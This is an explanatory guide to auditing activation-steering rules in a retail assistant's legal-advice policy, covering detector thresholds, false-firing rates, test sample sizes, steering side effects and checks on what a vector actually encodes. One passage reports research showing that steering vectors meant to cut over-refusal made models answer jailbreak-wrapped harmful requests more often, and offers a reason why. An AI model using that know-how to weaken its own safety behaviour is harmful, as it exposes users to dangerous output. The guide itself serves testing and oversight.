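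A classifier that used only word counts, without access to the model's internals, scored 0.914, so much of the benchmark could be solved from vocabulary, even with the near-misses included. The auditor should train such a classifier on the engineers' examples and run it on her own prompts. If it does as well as the rule's detector, she cannot tell from those prompts whether the detector has learned anything beyond vocabulary, and she needs harder ones.

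Wu and colleagues also tested how well the methods detect a rare concept. They added 3,600 negative examples, so that only about 1% of the test set contained the concept, and chose the best threshold again. At one layer of the smaller model, the F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for the difference of averages and from 0.77 to 0.16 for the principal component.

Tyagi (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied probes under conditions closer to actual service, where the behaviour is so rare that engineers have only a few confirmed cases. With one to ten positive examples, adding many negative ones generally worked better than keeping the two sets equal in size. A retailer that can find only a few genuine legal requests in its records should therefore not discard ordinary messages to make the two sets equal.

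### Rare requests and the choice of threshold

Suppose the assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 ask for legal advice. The detector catches 90% of those and fires wrongly on 1% of the others, so it fires correctly 900 times and wrongly 9,990 times. Only 8.3% of its 10,890 firings are correct, which means that most of the customers the rule sends to a lawyer didn't ask for legal advice.

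The detector's published accuracy is correct in this example. Its false firings outnumber its correct ones because inputs that should not trigger the rule are 999 times as common as inputs that should.

For nine out of ten firings to be correct, the rule can fire falsely at most 100 times alongside its 900 correct firings. That requires a false-firing rate of 100 in 999,000, or about 0.01%. Raising the threshold (or lowering it, for a rule that fires on low scores) reduces this rate, but the rule then misses more legal requests. The table shows an invented detector at four threshold settings, again with 1,000 legal requests in a million.

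| Setting | Requests caught | False-firing rate | Missed firings | False firings | Share of firings that are right | F1 on equal numbers of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very loose | 97% | 3% | 30 | 29,970 | 3% | 0.97 |
| Loose | 90% | 1% | 100 | 9,990 | 8% | 0.94 |
| Strict | 70% | 0.1% | 300 | 999 | 41% | 0.82 |
| Very strict | 50% | 0.01% | 500 | 100 | 83% | 0.67 |

The last column matters because CAST chooses its threshold by F1, and Lee and colleagues repeat each legal training prompt five times so that legal and other prompts are equally common. A search over this balanced data would pick the very loose setting, with nearly 30,000 false firings, because F1 on that data doesn't reflect how rare legal requests are. Lee and colleagues mention that engineers can tighten or loosen the threshold but do not explore this further.

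A better method is to weight each kind of error by the harm it does. If the retailer thinks one missed request does as much harm as ten false firings, the loose setting has a weighted total of 100 × 10 + 9,990, or 10,990, and the strict setting has 3,999, the lowest of the four. If a miss is as bad as a hundred false firings, perhaps because wrong legal advice could expose the company to a claim, the loose setting has the lowest total. The auditor cannot choose these weights for the retailer, but she can ask for them in writing and check that the installed threshold follows from them.

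### How many messages the test needs

Five hundred harmless prompts are too few to test whether a detector's false-firing rate is as low as 0.01%. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no false firings in n independent negative messages is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So if an auditor sees no false firings in n messages, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

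A clean run on 500 messages would show only that the rate is below 0.6%, which allows nearly 6,000 false firings in the retailer's million requests. To support a rate of 0.01%, she needs about 30,000 negative messages with no false firing. If one turns up, she needs roughly 47,000 in total, and if two turn up, roughly 63,000.

Even a good detector can fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.005%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 messages without an error. The auditor should therefore plan for a larger sample than the minimum.

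She can take a random sample of 30,000 messages from the retailer's archive, run the detector over it, and read only the messages on which it fires. If one message in a thousand is a legal request, the sample should contain about 30, and a detector that catches 90% of them would flag about 27. Any other message it flags is a false positive. The sample must resemble current traffic, though, and thousands of near-identical questions about parcels provide much less evidence than the same number of varied messages would.

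Missed firings are harder to find this way. In the example above, the 100 missed requests are among 989,110 messages on which the rule did not fire, or about one in 9,900. An auditor who read 1,000 of these messages at random would find no missed requests nine times out of ten. Reading the messages that scored just below the threshold is more efficient, but it overlooks any request that the detector scores very low, which may include requests without legal vocabulary. The purpose-written requests remain the main evidence for this half of the claim. With 300 of them and a detection rate of 90%, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way.

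### Combining conditions and the GAVEL approach

When a rule has several conditions joined by "or", each can add false firings. Five conditions with a 1% false-firing rate each give a combined rate of 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, if their errors are independent. The combined rate can range from 1%, if all five fire falsely on the same messages, to 5%, if no two ever fire falsely on the same message. The auditor should therefore test the complete rule as well as its parts.

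Joining conditions with "and" reduces false firings but misses more genuine cases. Suppose the detectors' errors are independent. Two detectors that each fire wrongly on 10% of messages would both do so on only 1%, but three detectors that each catch 95% of genuine cases would all catch the same case only 86% of the time.

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) builds entire rules on this principle. It trains detectors for 23 small elements of behaviour, called cognitive elements, such as creating content, making a threat, or telling the user to click on something. A rule then combines these elements, so phishing, for example, doesn't need a single detector of its own. The phishing rule fires if the model is creating content and is also telling someone to click or to provide something, or is dealing with personal information.

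For each element, Rozenfeld and colleagues take about 300 short texts that express it. They ask the model to think about the element by name while revising each text, and record its activations as it writes. They then train a small neural network to recognise all 23 elements from these recordings. During a conversation, the network processes five tokens at a time and marks each element as present or absent. In most of the experiments, an element counts as present once it has appeared anywhere in the conversation. A rule can respond by stopping the model, substituting a prepared reply or steering the activations, but Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only detection.

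GAVEL was tested on Mistral 7B with nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and tax scams. The test data for each kind consisted of 150 generated examples of misuse, 50 of them reserved for setting thresholds, and 500 generated near-misses, which were harmless conversations on closely related subjects. The near-misses for racism, for example, were questions about the culture or history of ethnic groups. GAVEL's average AUROC was 0.99, and its average false-firing rate rounds to zero. A classifier trained on whole categories of misuse scored 0.97, but it fired wrongly on 7% of near-misses on average and on 35% of those for phishing.

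For scams in which the model poses as a shop's customer service, three tables in the paper give false-firing rates of 0%, 4% and 14%, so an auditor would want to know the threshold and settings behind each. Even if a test finds no false firings in 500 conversations, the rule of three only rules out rates above 0.6% at 95% confidence.

Rozenfeld and colleagues also rebuilt CAST's detector for comparison, and it fired wrongly on 60% of near-misses. This result is probably unfair to CAST, because they joined whole conversations of up to 18 exchanges into one text, whereas the CAST paper tested the detector on single prompts. For tax scams, the rebuilt detector had an AUROC of 0.08, meaning it usually scored harmless conversations higher than scams. Making it fire on low scores instead of high ones, as CAST's own grid search could have done, would have given 0.92.

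In a smaller experiment, they trained the element detectors once on the outputs of the attention steps and once on another set of activations from the same layers. On harmless conversations, the false-firing rate was 1% with the attention outputs and 20% with the other activations. Two rules with the same examples and layers can therefore behave very differently, so the auditor's test has to read the activations at exactly the place where the installed rule reads them.

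Smaller elements should make errors easier to trace, because the log shows which elements fired and on which words. Suppose the retailer's rule required two elements, "the subject is law" and "the customer wants to know what to do". If the rule missed "can they really refuse to take it back?", the log might show that the second element fired and the first did not. The engineers would then know to extend the set of examples for the first element, whereas a single detector would give them only a low score.

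Engineers can also use the log to tell a faulty detector from a badly written rule. Suppose the retailer adopted GAVEL's phishing rule, and the assistant drafted a customer's complaint to the courier and later asked for her order number. The detectors would correctly find both of the rule's elements, creating content and telling someone to provide something, so the rule would fire on a harmless conversation. Better detectors wouldn't fix this, so the engineers would have to change the rule or require the two elements to appear closer together.

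The case for traceability rests on examples like this. Rozenfeld and colleagues print a harmless conversation about databases that every other method flagged as malicious, and suggest that a remark about "arbitrary results" caused the false alarms. Their guess is plausible, but they did not test whether auditors find the causes of errors faster or more accurately with GAVEL's logs. The element names need the same caution as the feature names in Goodfire's interface.

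### Messages unlike the training examples

Every figure so far depends on the test messages resembling real ones. Rozenfeld and colleagues provide some evidence of what happens when the two differ. GAVEL fired wrongly 8.8% of the time on everyday conversations from a collection called UltraChat, and 0.8% of the time on another collection, DialogSum. The classifier for whole categories, which had done worse on near-misses, did better here, at 3% and 0%. One possible reason is that GAVEL's detectors don't need ordinary conversations in training, which its makers count as an advantage. At 8.8%, the retailer would have nearly 88,000 false firings in a million requests.

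Detection can also drop when the inputs change. GAVEL caught 76% of phishing prompts from an outside collection, compared with about 95% on its makers' own test. Part of the difference may come from the elements, because a language model generated new ones for the outside prompts. Changing the language had less effect. With elements trained only on English texts, GAVEL caught between 86% and 98% of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin across four categories, with a false-firing rate of at most 2%.

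*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Google's Gemini models. It concludes that handling unfamiliar data "remains a difficult problem", both for probes and for language models that classify text. Many of its results have error bars too large for it to recommend any one probe design. The retailer's auditor should therefore expect some loss of accuracy on unfamiliar messages. To measure that loss, the auditor should hold back whole sources of messages, such as one country's customers or everything sent during a product recall, and compare the error rates.

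A detector with a good AUROC can still fire wrongly if its scores shift after the threshold is set. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examined detectors whose thresholds stayed fixed while the model received harmless updates. The false-firing rate changed, although the AUROC hardly did. This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rises by 0.02, the order stays the same, but many ordinary messages may now be on the wrong side of the threshold.

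Checks based on the order of the scores missed most of the damaging updates. A general test for changes in the data caught most of them, but also flagged about half of the harmless ones. Estimating the false-firing rate at the installed threshold from a trusted set of harmless prompts worked better. The retailer's auditor already has such a set in her 30,000 archived messages. To repeat the test, she runs the detector over them again and reads any that newly trigger the rule.

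## Testing what the model does once the rule fires

The detector's scores show which messages trigger the retailer's rule. The auditor has to read the replies to learn whether the assistant then declines and refers the customer to a lawyer. She also needs to know what else the vector changes, because the rule applies the same vector when it is triggered by mistake by a customer who doesn't want to sue.

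### Separating the detector's errors from the vector's

Kalajdzievski's formula for predicting how often a rule succeeds adds two shares of the requests: those where the rule fires and the vector works, and those where the rule stays off and the assistant behaves as stated unaided. He can add them because both cannot happen on the same message. Suppose the retailer's detector fires on 90% of requests for legal advice, the vector succeeds on 85% of those, and the assistant refers another 3% of all requests without help. The formula then predicts:

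0.90 × 0.85 + 0.03 = 0.795, or 79.5%

A perfect detector would raise this share to 85%, because the rule would always fire and there would be no unaided cases. Perfect steering would raise it to 93% (0.90 + 0.03), so the engineers should repair the vector first. The 85% may also be too high, because it assumes that steering would work equally well on the requests the detector now misses, which may be oddly worded.

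The auditor can measure each part by running the same messages three times. First, she turns the rule off but keeps the detector logging scores, which shows how many requests would trigger the rule and how many of the others the assistant refers anyway. Next, she forces the vector on for every message to learn how often steering works on the requests that would trigger the rule. Finally, she runs the rule as installed and compares the total number of referrals with the prediction.

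For a CAST rule, the prediction should match the observed result, apart from random variation in the replies, because CAST makes one decision per message. A clear mismatch would suggest that the serving software does something undocumented. For a LIMS rule, the prediction is only approximate because the detector can also fire on earlier tokens.

If 270 of her 300 purpose-written requests trigger the rule and steering works on 85% of them, the margin of error on that rate is about 4.3 percentage points either way, so a small difference between two versions of the vector could easily be due to chance.

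The same formula applies to messages that do not ask for legal advice. If the rule fires on 1% of them, the vector turns 70% of those replies into referrals, and the assistant wrongly refers another 0.1% by itself, then 0.8% of these messages get an unwanted referral, or about 8,000 in every million.

### Deciding whether a reply counts

All of these rates depend on how the auditor scores a reply. Kalajdzievski counted a reply to a harmful request as a refusal if its first 400 characters contained any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". He checked 100 replies by hand and found no errors, but those replies came from the unsteered model. A steering vector can make a model use one of these phrases without refusing. For example, the method would count "I'm sorry, I can't give legal advice, but the law entitles you to a full refund" as a refusal.

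The auditor should read each reply to the end and record whether it declines, whether it mentions a lawyer, and whether it gives legal advice anywhere. A reply succeeds only if it declines, mentions a lawyer and gives no legal advice. If she uses a language model to score thousands of replies, she should check its scores against human scores, particularly on steered replies.

### What the LIMS experiments found

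Kalajdzievski tested his rules in Mistral 7B, using 100 training examples per task, half with the concept and half without. In one task, the model had to answer "yes" if a given answer contained invented information. In another, it had to decline a question when the accompanying text did not contain the answer. In a third, it had to refuse harmful requests that ended with the opening words of a compliant reply. The table shows how often the model behaved correctly with a single rule.

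| Task | Concept present: no steering | Vector always on | With rule | Concept absent: no steering | Vector always on | With rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented information | 25.6% | 99.3% | 78.0% | 80.9% | 2.6% | 79.6% |
| Missing information | 24.0% | 92.8% | 75.5% | 99.1% | 40.2% | 83.6% |
| Harmful requests | 25.2% | 80.0% | 73.6% | 98.2% | 45.2% | 96.4% |

The rule kept most of the vector's benefit and avoided most of its damage, but the part that needed repair varied. On new examples, the detectors for invented and missing information caught only about 71% of the cases they should have, while their vectors worked on more than 90%. The detector for harmful requests caught 96.4%, and its vector was the weaker part.

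These published rates allow a rough check of the formula. Assuming the unsteered model does equally well whether or not the detector fires, the formula predicts success on 78%, 73% and 78% of cases where the concept is present. The measured success rates were 78.0%, 75.5% and 73.6%.

On questions that the model should have answered, the rule led to more errors than the detector's firings on the last token can explain. In the missing-information task, the detector fired on the last token of 10.5% of these questions, and the unsteered model got 0.9% of them wrong. Together, these could account for errors on at most 11.4% of the questions, but the model got 16.4% wrong with the rule. The likely cause is firing on earlier tokens, since Kalajdzievski found that this detector stayed active over the last three tokens of the prompt. With 500 training examples, false firings again led to results outside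 the range he had predicted, and he suspected the same cause. An auditor who logs only the last token would miss firings on earlier tokens.

He also compared LIMS with preference tuning, which trains the model's weights on pairs of better and worse replies, and few-shot prompting, which places worked examples, here ten, before the question. Averaged over cases with and without the concept, LIMS scored 83.0%, 79.6% and 85.0% on the three tasks. Preference tuning scored 98.9%, 61.9% and 99.8%, and few-shot prompting scored 50.5%, 78.6% and 52.6%.

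Some of these scores need a closer look:

- The 83.0% for invented information comes from a pair of rules, one of which steers towards "no" when the concept is absent. The single rule averages 78.8%.
- For few-shot prompting on missing information, an appendix lists runs of 34.7%, 33.7% and 49.6%. Their mean is half of the published 78.6%. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions support the higher figure, so the appendix is probably wrong.
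- Few-shot prompting scored over 99% on harmful requests when the worked examples included the attack phrase. Kalajdzievski left this version out of the main comparison because it reveals the attack to the model.

Preference tuning clearly did best on two of the three tasks, but the two models it improved most got worse at open-ended conversation. On MT-Bench, which scores such conversation out of ten, they fell to 6.72 and 6.93, compared with 7.30 for the unsteered model. The LIMS models scored between 7.30 and 7.33. Their scores are good evidence that the rules didn't affect unrelated conversations, but much weaker evidence about the vectors' side effects. If a rule hardly ever fires during MT-Bench, the score will stay the same however much damage its vector does. To find a vector's side effects, the auditor has to force it on.

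### A vector that also made answers longer

In the fourth task, a rule made the model reason step by step when given a maths problem. Kalajdzievski built the vector from prompts with and without an instruction to think step by step, and measured accuracy relative to that achieved with the instruction.

| Set-up | Accuracy, relative to the instruction | Average tokens, maths | Average tokens, other questions |
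|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55.5% | 133.4 | 47.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 100% | 197.7 | 82.5 |
| Vector always on | 72.2% | 254.9 | 100.3 |
| Rule | 72.2% | 150.4 | 47.8 |

Without the detector, the vector doubled the average length of answers to questions unrelated to maths, from 47.5 to 100.3 tokens. The detector prevented this, as intended, keeping the average at 47.8.

The vector made maths answers longer but less accurate than the written instruction did, and Kalajdzievski suspects that it captured wordiness along with reasoning. The rule closed only 38% of the gap between no steering and the instruction (16.7 of 44.5 points), although he says it recovers most of the benefit of step-by-step prompting. The model already reached 55.5% without help. An auditor should always check how much of a success rate the model would have reached without steering.

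The maths rule still worked on a version of the test with different names and numbers. When Kalajdzievski installed the rules for all four tasks in one model, no score fell by more than two percentage points. The merged versions, however, needed new strengths, and their scores fell by up to three points.

These experiments show that a separate detector and vector can work together, and that a hundred examples can be enough. The retailer can't use them to predict its own success rate, because they all used one model with seven billion parameters, which starts with obvious weaknesses. Without steering, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 84.5% on missing information and 97.9% on harmful requests, better than the rules built from 100 examples. With 500 examples, the rule for harmful requests matched GPT-4o at about 98%, but the rule for missing information still scored lower. A stronger model may have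 less to gain from a rule, and these experiments don't show whether the rule's side effects would be smaller.

### Choosing the strength

Steering usually works better as strength increases, until the replies start to break down. Kalajdzievski's search relies on this pattern and repeatedly tests the midpoint of the widest gap next to the best strength found so far. The search doesn't account for prompts without the concept, so it doesn't favor a gentler setting that works almost as well.

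The table gives invented results for the retailer's rule. The third column covers messages that trigger the rule by mistake.

| Strength | Legal requests declined and referred | Mistakenly triggered messages still answered properly | Garbled replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 90% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| 1.7 | 85% | 40% | 1% |
| 2.5 | 86% | 15% | 6% |
| 4.0 | 60% | 2% | 35% |

A strength of 2.5 is best if you look only at the second column. Reducing it to 1.7 lowers the success rate by one percentage point but lets many more of the customers for whom the rule fired wrongly get a proper answer. With 9,990 false firings in a million requests, as in the earlier example, that would be about 2,500 more people. If the retailer cares a lot about false firings, it might even choose 1.0. It should weigh the two kinds of error the same way it did when setting the threshold.

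Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered models to stop refusing innocent requests that sound harmful. They chose the steering strength with the largest difference between the share of innocent requests answered and the share of harmful ones answered. For vectors made from a difference of averages, the chosen strengths were 1, 2, 4 and 5 in four models.

A strength therefore means little outside its own model. It also depends on the length of the vector, since doubling the vector v and halving the strength α gives the same αv. The auditor should ask for the length of αv relative to that of a typical activation at that layer. This ratio shows how large a change the rule makes, and it lets her notice if a later version makes a larger one at the same nominal strength.

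### Why steering fails or reverses on some messages

A vector with a good average success rate can still make things worse on some messages. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this in Llama 2 7B with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set about a different behaviour. They made every vector by subtracting averages. For each test question, they compared the model's raw scores for the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that does not. Steering should raise the first score relative to the second, but on about a third of all questions it did the opposite. That share ranged from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others.

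The result shows that a vector with a good average effect can shift the model the wrong way on many individual inputs. But steering may have reversed fewer than a third of the model's answers, because even a tiny shift in the wrong direction counts, whether or not the answer changes. The model also picked from two fixed options, whereas the retailer's assistant has to write a whole reply.

The averaging partly explains this. Each difference is the activation from an example with the behaviour minus the activation from its counterpart without it. If activations had only two numbers, the differences for three pairs might be (1.0, 0.1), (0.9, −0.1) and (1.1, 0.0). Their average is (1.0, 0.0), and all three point almost exactly the same way. Three other pairs might give (2.0, 0.0), (−0.5, 1.0) and (0.0, −1.0), which average to (0.5, 0.0). Only the first of these points along the average, while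 the second points partly backwards and the third is at right angles to it. The average alone doesn't show this spread, so it still looks like a good vector.

Braun and colleagues measured this agreement with the cosine between each difference and the averaged vector. Behaviours with higher agreement were easier to steer and had fewer reversals. Behaviours whose two sets of activations separated cleanly along the vector were also easier to steer. They measured this separation with d′, the distance between the two averages divided by the spread of the activations around them. In a master's thesis on the same model and data, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that a single straight direction is often too simple for the behaviour engineers want.

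The auditor can calculate these measures from the engineers' examples before she reads any replies. CAST attaches a refusing and a complying opening to each message, so its examples come in pairs and she can check their agreement. A LIMS behaviour vector comes from comparing two groups of different messages, so she can use only the separation measure. Low values are a good reason to test more, but high values do not rule out failures. The evidence for the measures comes from comparing behaviours with one another, so they help predict which behaviours will steer well, but not which customer's message will go wrong.

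The number of examples also affects how stable the vector is. Braun and colleagues got noticeably different vectors each time they sampled 5 to 30 examples at random, but almost the same vector, with cosines above 0.99, when they sampled 200 to 500. Kalajdzievski's vectors for invented and missing information used 15 and 17 examples of correct behaviour, within the unstable range. Those vectors worked anyway, but the retailer's engineers should recompute their own vector from several random samples to see how much it changes.

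Braun and colleagues wrote their training prompts in seven different ways and got steering vectors that performed about equally well, even though some pairs had a cosine similarity as low as 0.07. So if the auditor writes her own examples and her vector points in a different direction from the engineers', she should compare what the two vectors do before deciding that either is wrong.

To find reversals directly, she can list the requests that the assistant handled properly with the vector off and badly with it on. She should sort them by subject and form, such as faulty goods, debts, injuries, long complaints and one-line questions. A vector that works on 85% of requests overall might work on nearly all requests about refunds but only half of those about injuries, which could worry the retailer most.

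### Carrying a result over to another model

The auditor should not accept published results from another model as evidence for the engineers' model, and *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) shows why. The study covered up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods tested, function vectors and task vectors, compress a few worked examples of a task into a vector, so that the model can do the task without seeing the examples. The tasks included giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words.

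They compared each model's accuracy under steering with its accuracy when given five worked examples. Function vectors with the usual settings reached at least 90% of the five-example accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. A long search for the best layer, strength and number of components raised this to 52%. The figure for task vectors was 35%. In about a quarter of the combinations, even the best function vector did not reach half the five-example accuracy. These figures are optimistic because they use the best setting found for each combination.

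The best layer and strength varied widely among models and tasks. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear pattern linking this variation to the number of layers, the vocabulary size or other features of the models' design. Their third method, DoLa, compares the model's predictions at different layers to favour factual answers. It helped the original Llama considerably but hardly helped most of the other models.

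None of these methods makes its vector by contrasting examples with and without a behaviour, so the success rates do not apply to CAST or LIMS. But contrastive vectors also need a suitable layer and strength, and nobody can yet predict these from a model's specifications. If the retailer changes its model, the engineers have to rebuild the rule and the auditor has to repeat her tests, even if the new model is closely related to the old one.

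### Side effects that appear when the inputs change

A vector can do its job and still damage something nearby. Goyal and Daumé call the absence of such damage specificity, and they divide it into three kinds:

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and its ability at unrelated tasks.
- Control specificity means that it keeps behaviour closely related to what the engineers are changing. If they want fewer refusals of innocent requests, it must still refuse harmful ones.
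- Robust specificity means that it keeps this related behaviour when the inputs differ from the training examples, for instance when someone disguises a harmful request.

They applied these tests to two uses of steering in four models with two to eight billion parameters, and compared five methods of making a vector. One subtracts averages, another takes the weights of a classifier, and two more train the vector to make good answers more likely. The last, partial orthogonalisation, takes the direction for mistaken refusals, removes part of its overlap with the direction for proper refusals, and then erases the remaining direction from the activations. Each vector used 256 training examples and acted without a detector.

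The first use was to stop models refusing innocent requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, and it mostly worked. On questions like the training examples, the share of innocent requests that Llama 8B answered rose from 84% to between 88% and 94%. On a harder set from another source, partial orthogonalisation raised the share from 43% to 100%, but one of the trained vectors lowered it to 22%. General knowledge, maths and fluency mostly did not get worse. The main exception was the method used to train that vector.

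To test control specificity, Goyal and Daumé gave the steered models plainly worded harmful requests. To test robust specificity, they put each of 25 published jailbreak prompts, texts designed to get past a model's safeguards, before each of 100 harmful requests, for 2,500 tests. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether the replies were harmful. The table shows the range of safety scores across the five methods, where 100% means no harmful replies.

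| Model | Plain harmful requests, before | After steering | With jailbreak prompts, before | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 97% | 87–98% | 55% | 25–36% |
| Qwen 7B | 88% | 85–93% | 60% | 42–55% |
| Llama 3B | 95% | 87–96% | 92% | 77–84% |
| Gemma 2B | 92% | 96% | 60% | 44–50% |

Steering usually changed safety little on plain requests, but with jailbreak prompts, safety fell for every model and every method. Someone who tested only plain requests would have concluded that most of these vectors were safe. Llama 8B's safety score fell by 19 to 30 percentage points, which the paper describes as 35% to 55% because it measures the fall relative to the starting score.

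Goyal and Daumé had already taken the precaution of adding harmful requests with proper refusals to the training examples for these vectors, or of removing the vectors' overlap with the direction for proper refusals. The results were broadly similar without the added refusals. In Llama 8B, the vector made by subtracting averages lost 28 points with or without them.

The second use was to make models follow a supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in training. In Llama 8B, steering raised the share of answers that followed the text from 35% to between 52% and 57%. With no text, the model answered about as well as before, scoring between 43% and 52% compared with 49% without steering. Goyal and Daumé then supplied texts on a related but irrelevant subject. For a question about who won a college basketball championship in 1994, the text named the 1996 winner. Correct answers fell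 from 46% to between 21% and 25%, and the other three models also got worse with every method. The vectors seem to make the models follow any text, whether or not it is relevant.

Goyal and Daumé offer an explanation for the jailbreak results based on the models' activations. They plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests that look harmless would then also make it more willing to answer jailbreak requests. This explanation fits the results, but a two-dimensional plot of activations with several thousand dimensions does not prove it. Goyal and Daumé also argue that the methods that work best tend to lose the most safety. In Llama 8B, however, partial orthogonalisation made by far the largest gain on the harder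 set of innocent requests and lost less safety than two of the other methods.

The retailer's rule makes the assistant decline more often, so there is no reason to expect the same loss of safety. But if the shop also sold kitchen knives, it might add a rule to stop the assistant from refusing questions about cutting meat. That rule would push the assistant toward refusing less, as Goyal and Daumé's vectors do. Its detector would limit the damage only if it stayed off for disguised harmful requests. It might not, because such requests are made to look innocent.

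The three kinds of specificity are still a useful plan for testing the legal-advice rule. For general specificity, the auditor forces the vector on and checks whether the assistant can still give a correct delivery date. For control specificity, she checks whether it still explains the shop's own returns policy, which is close to legal advice but allowed. For robustness, she repeats those questions inside long conversations, in other languages, and with a pasted email from a solicitor. The tests measure the harm done when the rule fires, and she combines the results with the firing rate on the same messages to estimate how many customers would be affected.

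### Subtler changes to the writing

Steering can also change how a reply reads while leaving it fluent. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared steered and unsteered answers from three models with eight or nine billion parameters, using questions about 11 behaviours. A language model scored each answer for 15 qualities, including formality, ambiguity, repetition and whether the answer supports its claims with evidence. Steering changed the scores significantly in 424 of 495 combinations of model, behaviour and quality.

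Steered answers were significantly more ambiguous in 94% of the comparisons and more contradictory in 91%. Formality changed less consistently, falling in 46% of the comparisons and rising in 30%. Reasoning became deeper in one model but shallower in the other two. Stronger steering generally caused larger changes. The scorer agreed only moderately with a human reader on most of these qualities, so small differences deserve little weight, but the increase in contradiction is too consistent to dismiss easily.

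Developers often look for this kind of damage with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Fluent text scores low even if it contradicts itself, and Adarsh and colleagues found that perplexity correlated at most modestly with any of the 15 qualities. A reply such as "We can't advise on this, but you're clearly in the right, though it may depend" would look fine by that measure. The auditor would have to read it to notice that it is a bad reply for the retailer.

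Adarsh and colleagues also tried to undo the changes by adding a second vector for the affected quality. This restored the original score in 78% of the cases they treated, and in about 93% of those the model still preferred the answer that steering had favoured. They treated only answers that steering had moved from one end of the scale to the other, which an operator could not pick out in advance. They tried several strengths on each answer and counted a success if any worked. A service has to fix one strength beforehand, so it would probably restore fewer. The second vector would also become part of the rule, so the auditor would have to test its side effects.

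## Testing whether the vector carries the concept on its label

Suppose the retailer's rule has passed every test so far. It fires on requests for legal advice, and the assistant then declines and refers the customer to a lawyer. These results fit the engineers' name for the behaviour vector, "decline legal questions and refer", but they would be the same if the vector simply made "I can't advise on that, but a lawyer could" a likely opening, whatever the customer had asked. A vector that makes the assistant generally unhelpful might also produce them.

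The auditor relies on the label to predict the vector's effect on messages she has not tested, so a wrong label can mislead her even when every tested reply is good. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives an example from Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. A vector built to favour correct answers favoured whichever answer the model already gave the higher probability, even when that answer was wrong. Anyone who tested it only on questions the model usually gets right would have concluded that it carried correctness.

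Goyal and Daumé's specificity tests measure what else a vector damages, including when the inputs change. The tests below are meant to identify what produces the intended change.

### Cross-Rule Transfer

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, propose a test for vectors that are supposed to repair a fault in a model's reasoning. The test applies the vector to related problems that the model already solves. A real repair should do no harm there, but a vector that only pushes the model towards one answer will push it towards that answer on these problems too.

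The main case is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The model reads a fact and a conclusion, and must answer "entailment" if the conclusion follows or "contradiction" if the fact rules it out. It correctly accepts that if Alice is a friend of Bob, Bob is a friend of Alice. But it also accepts that if Alice is married to Bob, Alice is married to Alice. In a test of 16,384 problems, it missed all 4,957 contradictions.

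Yuan and Vlachos made the vector from contradiction problems, with worked examples in the prompt. They averaged the activations for 100 problems that the model got right and subtracted the average for 100 that it got wrong. Both groups contain the same kind of problem, but every right answer ends in the word "contradiction" and every wrong one in "entailment", so the vector also includes the difference between the two words.

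They first added the vector only to the kinds of problem that call for "contradiction". An oracle, a perfect detector that no real service would have, identified these problems in advance. The model then got every contradiction problem right, and the other problems were unaffected because the vector was never added to them.

Cross-Rule Transfer removes the oracle. It has four steps:

1. Run the model without steering and find related kinds of problem on which it is already right at least 95% of the time.
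2. Add the vector to every one of those problems.
3. Measure how far accuracy falls, check that chance cannot explain the fall, and count how often the model now wrongly gives the answer that the vector promotes.
4. If accuracy stays at 95% or above, classify the vector as a repair. If it falls significantly and most errors are that one answer, classify the vector as an override that merely forces the answer.

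On 500 problems whose correct answer was "entailment", accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. The model answered "contradiction" to two of them before steering and 298 after.

If the detector is good, a bad vector can therefore go unnoticed until the detector misfires. In the earlier example, the retailer's detector fired wrongly 9,990 times in a million requests. A vector that ruined 59% of the good answers it affected would cause about 5,900 bad replies. The assistant's overall success rate would fall by only 0.6 percentage points, which a general quality check could easily miss.

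### Is the vector only changing the wording?

Yuan and Vlachos also tried a much cruder intervention, adding a constant to the model's raw score for the label they wanted without changing its activations. With the oracle, this also solved every contradiction problem without side effects. On three other reasoning tests, its accuracy was identical to the vector's.

The timing of the steering supported the same conclusion. Adding the vector only where the model writes its final label changed the label but not the written reasoning before it, and this was enough for a full recovery. Adding the vector only during that reasoning produced no recovery.

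*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes another check, which keeps the task the same but changes what the output labels stand for. The unsteered models followed the new meanings. If the vector had changed the model's underlying judgement, the effect of steering on the labels should have reversed too, but it did not. The retailer's auditor could have the assistant answer "A" for "I can advise on this" and "B" for "ask a lawyer", and then swap the letters. If the vector promotes "B" under both arrangements, it represents the letter rather than the concept on its label.

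She can also compare steering with simply starting every reply to a legal request with "I can't advise on that, but a lawyer could". If those replies are as good as the steered ones, she has no evidence that the vector does more than supply an opening.

### Applying the transfer test to the retailer

For the transfer test, the auditor needs messages that touch on legal matters but that the assistant already answers properly, such as questions about the returns policy or a request for an invoice to send to a lawyer. She forces the vector on for all of them. If the assistant now refers these customers to a lawyer too, the vector carries "decline and refer" but nothing specific to legal advice.

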